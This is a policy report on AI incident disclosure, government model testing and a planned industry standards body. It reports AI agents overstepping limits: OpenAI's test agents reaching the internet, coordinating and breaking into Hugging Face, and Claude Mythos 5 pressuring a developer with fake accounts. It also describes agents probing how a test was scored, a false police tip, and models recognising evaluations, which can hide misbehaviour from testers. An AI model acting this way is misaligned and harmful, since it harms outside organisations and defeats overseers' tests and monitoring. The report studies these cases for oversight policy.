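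The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He pointed to developers' bilateral arrangements with the government, the Forum's agreement and the existing ISACs. He asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could get access to information that companies volunteer to agencies. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* also favours using existing centres. CISA has already published a playbook on how AI companies can volunteer information about incidents.

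Meserole and IT-ISAC both represent existing channels, so they can be expected to prefer them, but the slow progress of the official AI-ISAC supports their point about speed. Whether a new body is worth the wait depends on who is missing warnings now. If power companies aren't hearing about attacks on AI systems, the electricity sector's own ISAC can tell them, and if xAI isn't hearing about new jailbreaks, the Forum can extend its agreement to include xAI. The strongest argument for a new body is the exchange that Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which secret intelligence has to reach several competing developers at once. Neither a company's bilateral channel with the government nor an agreement among companies necessarily does that.

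### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and given the agents no direct access to the internet. The agents found a way to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed the police. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose system it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

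An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its own agents. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI was therefore quick to tell others once it understood what had happened. It was slow to understand, and its report lists several missed chances:

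- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed some of the weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

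OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A better agreement between companies would not have solved this, because the people who might have sent a warning didn't know they had anything to warn about. A clear internal rule might have solved it, such as one requiring staff to stop a test and tell senior management whenever an agent gets onto the internet without permission. OpenAI is now writing such rules, covering what staff must escalate and how urgently.

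The company did tell the maker of the compromised server software about a flaw within a day of finding the damage. Software firms have long had customs for reporting flaws to each other, but AI developers had none for reporting that an agent had escaped from a test.

When responding to the attack, Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security researchers, but that access would have been more useful before the attack.

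The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three occasions on which its models had broken into real companies, which neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This response to a public announcement is more specific evidence that disclosure works than anything the Forum has published about its confidential channel.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said publicly that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly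 to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That difference matters to other developers trying to prevent a similar attack.

METR disclosed several limits to its investigation. It took no payment but accepted free credits to run AI models, and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, so METR did not examine whether the company should have raised the alarm sooner. Investigators who need an invitation will always face pressure not to discourage other companies from inviting them in, and METR admits that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to submit the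 most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of refusing to hand over details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

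No court has tested these figures, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But if the figures are roughly right, the public heard about only a third of the cases, and OpenAI chose which ones. The Forum is right that a reporting scheme needs a precise definition of an incident, and this dispute suggests that companies shouldn't be the only ones to write that definition.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

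A much smaller incident took place on 18 July, three days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

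The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic says it also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies that its models had affected. It published its findings two days after contacting the police.

The tip did little harm because a spam filter stopped it from reaching a detective. It could otherwise have wasted weeks of work or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person before anyone knew its source. The police had not learned of the tip through Anthropic's July review, which covered tests where models had to break into software. A company that searches only for the kind of failure it has just read about can easily miss other kinds.

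It's also hard to see which existing channel would have carried this warning. A false tip doesn't fit the Forum's agreement well, because it isn't a jailbreak or an attack on a model and hardly shows a capability for large-scale harm. Under the Forum's approach to reporting, it might count as a minor event that companies should discuss among themselves. But the police needed to know, and neither the police nor Hugging Face belongs to the Forum.

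A duty to notify anyone affected by an AI system would close that gap, and some laws already require certain reports to the authorities. But if the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that rarely checks its logs will rarely have anything to report. Regulators would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records that someone else can inspect.

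## What happens when governments test companies' models?

A government institute gets access to a model, often before its release, and tries to make it do something dangerous. It then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. Developers have fixed flaws found in these tests. But companies choose what to share, outside testers may get only a couple of weeks, and some of the newest models usually consider that they might be in a test.

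### How a test runs

The best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their agreements with companies are mostly confidential, but the published accounts show roughly how a test proceeds:

1. The developer agrees to let the institute examine its unreleased models. CAISI's agreements also cover tests after release and joint research.
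2. The developer provides the model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to write malicious code doesn't show what it could do for someone who got round the refusal.
3. The institute runs its tests within an agreed period. Since June 2026 the US government has asked developers for up to 30 days.
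4. Some tests measure capability. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Others measure safeguards, with testers looking for jailbreaks in the version that customers will use.
5. The institute reports its findings to the developer, usually in private, and may brief other parts of government.
6. The developer decides whether to fix anything, and whether and when to release the model.

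### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as a research organisation, not a regulator, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its first two years, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its tests cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

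CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has a narrower focus. Desmarais (2026) lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One model can go through several evaluations, so this total doesn't mean CAISI is the busier of the two.

The British institute publishes much of its work, including some of its testing software and an April 2026 assessment of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI can test in classified settings and bring in specialists from across government through a task force called TRAINS. Classified testing helps when the test questions are secret, as they might be for weapons, but outsiders can't check the results.

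On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. The announcement extended coverage to xAI, which isn't part of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but didn't mention Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements or say what it would do about a bad result. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first.

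A month later President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* suggests the scheme may not work because it is unclear what developers get in return.

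Officials settled the detailed framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, the British institute could lose its early access to American models.

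"De facto licensing" is a strong term for a voluntary scheme, but it is partly justified. Under the order, developers can refuse a request for a preview, but one that remembers how the government caused two leading models to go offline in June may not feel free to do so.

### Can institutes compare their results?

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an international network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over companies. Its members mostly work on how to test models, so that one country can use another's results.

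In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, for example about crimes or private information. An AI model and human reviewers each judged the answers.

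The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, and some prompts needed adapting to the local culture as well as translating. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and get different scores because one had a better translation or a stricter judge. To compare scores, institutes need to use the same marking instructions as well as the same questions.

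The exercise helped develop testing methods, but it was much easier to arrange than a pre-deployment test. Anyone could download the two models, so no company had to reveal an unreleased product. Neither model was among the most capable of the time.

Some institutes cooperate bilaterally. In May 2026 UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on good testing practice, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI.

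### Do developers fix what testers find?

The clearest public cases date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, but CAISI had found them only after the product's release.

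The British institute's work with OpenAI comes closer to the purpose of pre-deployment testing. Its staff began trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its safeguards. Anthropic also let government testers try several versions of its safeguards before deployment. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, and Anthropic said this led it to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

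Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative. They are still good evidence that testing leads to repairs, because a company that invented a repair would risk two governments denying it. But they don't show how many known flaws remained when the products went on sale, or whether a finding has ever delayed a release.

The UK government reported in December 2025 that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a newer model, about 40 times as long as the minutes needed for the previous generation. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The testers work with developers on these safeguards and probably deserve some of the credit, but the developers also had their own reasons to improve them.

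### When the test itself causes harm

Testing a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. In one UK AISI exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to capture a flag from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, as was standard practice there at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

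The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing around the end of September. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them.

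The institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Testing a model without internet access is safer for bystanders but less like a real attack, so it may make the model look less capable than it is. Testers will have to accept some inaccuracy or build much better imitations of the internet.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Governments publish little about how far they trust a developer's own safety case. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has published more. In August 2026 Anthropic issued an assessment of the risks from its models between February and July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

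Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without anyone noticing. It says the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try to cause a catastrophe.

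Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model would therefore weaken METR's reason for thinking the risk is low, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

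The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company checked their work. So in this case Anthropic let METR publish serious criticism.

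METR now has much better access. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as the company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The planned industry standards body could become another tester.

Better access has not meant that the public sees more. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would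 say the same, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

METR could still state its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. They don't answer the objection about authority, which also applies to government institutes as long as testing is voluntary, though a government, unlike METR, can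 pass a law if companies stop cooperating.

### How much can a short test show?

Models can quickly become too capable for a test to measure. In pre-release testing in June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

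METR estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could succeed about half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The margin of error ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, The Decoder reports in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR couldn't tell whether the model could manage a day's work or more than a week's.

METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic about the model's capabilities, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background on earlier models. It supplemented this with its own tests. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In such cases, an outside evaluator is partly checking the company's reasoning and has to trust the company for many of the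 facts.

### Models that suspect a test

More time and access would not solve the problem of models recognising tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, covers the institute's recent pre-deployment tests. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do.

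A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may behave as usual. But if suspicion improves a model's behaviour, test results can be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them. If it is suspicious 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 9% of those cases overall, more than 20 times as often as in testing.

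Testers could discard the runs in which the model showed suspicion, but that would leave about 40 runs out of a thousand, and the model may have been suspicious in some of those without showing it. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, the true rate of misbehaviour could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Anthropic and UK AISI both investigated the incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were more aware of being tested. Better training should also improve how the models behave with customers, but an improvement that comes from test awareness may not carry over.

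One response is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring what models do in real use, usually by having another AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The British institute treats this as a research priority. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

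## Could an industry standards body set and enforce common rules?

An industry body could probably set common rules for frontier AI, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one. Enforcement is the weak point. The companies modelled their plan on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, which can put a firm out of business because federal law makes membership compulsory and a public regulator backs it. Reports so far indicate that the AI plan has neither compulsory membership nor a regulator's backing. The record of other industries suggests that such a body can improve safety when something outside it forces members to follow its rules, and may achieve little otherwise.

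### How the plan took shape in 2026

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, sometimes under a government regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI on 14 July 2026. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

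Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains. Once the process was shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power, The Straits Times reports.

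Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The watchdog would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator that supervises FINRA.

That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

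Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had started discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no plans for government oversight. In ten weeks the idea had lost its public supervisor and the eventual legal requirement to take part, which would have given it most of its power.

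The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December 2026, though their target date had not yet passed.

### What the Standards Authority would do

李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
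- accrediting independent auditors

Specifying how to carry out companies' existing promises could be quite valuable. If the Authority defined vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with a number, outsiders could check whether a company had crossed its own threshold, and the company could no longer change that threshold by itself.

The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. CAISI already runs some tests, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex ones. They want the Authority to supplement CAISI's tests, though nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

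Membership is also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

The group has considered former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for one of its top jobs, along with Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the technical problems well, but Christiano would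 help set standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern.

### Where the US administration stands

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this document.

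The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls this provision an overlooked concession. Earlier in September, Trump had suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely.

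Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

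*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027, so the task force's recommendations were not yet due in early December. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules. Its stated aims include preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

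The task force wants developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and Michael is to build a system for this. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. However, the FTC can already sue companies for deceiving the public, so a developer that signs a promise and secretly breaks it runs some legal risk even if the promise itself has no penalty.

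Officials disagree about how much further to go. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that it would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials rely instead on outside audits and direct reports to company boards. They think these create liability under securities law that is as serious as traditional oversight.

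This argument has some merit, because shareholders can sue if auditors tell a company's board that its model is dangerous and the company tells investors that the model is safe. But securities law protects investors, and a model can do terrible harm to other people without moving the share price much.

Clayton's background suggests he would favour a self-regulatory body. He used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and Nguyen expects him to give the companies tacit approval. So the administration's position is to let the industry write the standards and decide later whether the government needs powers to enforce them.

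### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. Several legal powers make those firms obey it:

- **Compulsory membership.** Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and stay in business.
- **Fees.** Members pay for FINRA, so it can hire examiners without asking Congress for money each year. A firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership.
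- **Examinations.** FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony. Refusing to cooperate is an offence that can end a broker's career.
- **Penalties.** FINRA can fine firms and individuals, suspend them, bar people from the industry and expel firms.
- **Supervision.** The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Anyone who loses there can go to a federal court.

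Compulsory membership matters most because it determines how large the other penalties can be. In the testing game from the first section, testing is worthwhile when *p* × *F*, the chance of detection times the penalty, is more than 1. A member of a voluntary body can always quit, so *F* can't be larger than the value of membership to that member.

Suppose membership is worth 3 to a developer, mostly because customers trust the badge, and the body detects one skipped test in five. The expected penalty for skipping a test is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is too small to deter the developer. Now suppose developers must be members to sell a frontier model in the United States, which makes membership worth 100. The threat of expulsion then deters skipping even if the body detects only one case in 50, because the expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

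A threat also has to be believable. FINRA can expel one small broker out of thousands with little effect on the market. An authority with three founding members would find it very hard to expel Google, and would lose a large part of its income if it did. It would need smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as fines or publicly reporting failed audits, and enough members to keep operating if it expelled one.

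A private body also can't easily hold such powers alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably requires a public agency to review such a decision first. If Congress made membership of the AI authority compulsory, it would probably have to give a public agency the final say.

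A body with all these powers can still fail. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. FINRA said in its defence that the fraud ran through his investment advice business, which it had no authority to inspect. An AI body that examined only models about to be released could also miss serious problems, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies during testing.

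### What happened when other industries policed themselves?

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that members had to promise to follow. In its first decade, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check their reports, and the association did not expel those who fell behind.

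Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a public register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. From the data for 1987 to 1996, weighted by how toxic each chemical was, they calculated how much each factory released compared with others of its size in the same line of business. They then compared how quickly members and non-members of the programme improved.

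Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that joined also tended to be larger and more polluting to begin with. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

The companies chose whether to join, so members might have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. They found that toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher at members' plants. But in a companion study they found that the programme cut accidents by about two-thirds.

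One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a weak standards body for AI might help with failures that hurt developers and their customers, but it would do less about fraud, where the victims are strangers.

The American nuclear industry had a more encouraging experience. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses those whose plants rank lowest.

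In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's influence depends on the regulator, because managers listened to private criticism when they knew the regulator would step in next.

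INPO also has leverage through insurance. The plants' owners insure them through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. No law requires operators to join INPO, but running a reactor without that insurance is hardly practical, and a bad grade raises premiums even if nothing goes wrong.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO succeeded.

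The table sets the AI plan beside the other three bodies.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must companies join?** | Yes, by law | In practice, for insurance | Only to stay in the trade association | Undecided |
| **Who pays?** | Members | Members | Members | Probably members |
| **Are there inspections?** | Yes | Yes | Members reported on themselves | Outside auditors, perhaps also its own tests |
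| **What are the penalties?** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grades, higher premiums | Expulsion in theory | Not set out |
| **Is there a public regulator behind it?** | Yes, the SEC | Yes, for the plants | Yes, for pollution, but not for the codes | No |

The Authority probably has the fees and something like the examinations, but it lacks the rest. That makes it stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s and much weaker than FINRA or INPO.

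Competition is another reason to doubt that AI companies can copy INPO. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies in the 1980s and could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Google want the same customers, and a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so sharing it could help a competitor. But AI companies do share the motive that nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island, because one terrible accident could lead to strict rules for all of them. An insurer could also push AI developers to join a similar body by making membership a condition of coverage.

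### Who would write the rules?

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies in one country setting them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were also unhappy when the White House kept its August testing framework private.

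Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest in saying this. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability would also burden the founders first and leave most companies unaffected. But his fear has precedent. In the 1970s an executive of a firm that made safety devices for boilers held a post on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped obtain an official letter from the society implying that a rival's device was unsafe, and his firm's salespeople showed it to customers. The rival, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

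Nguyen would expand the membership beyond the six companies that signed the accord, adding hospitals and banks that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, the new members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. FINRA's board already works partly like this, because its public members must outnumber its industry members. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest and shift the board's attention away from the public's priorities.

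An authority that lives on fees from OpenAI and Google would also be tempted to go easy on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore proposes letting industry pay for shared testing tools, but using only neutral money to fund decisions about what "safe" means.

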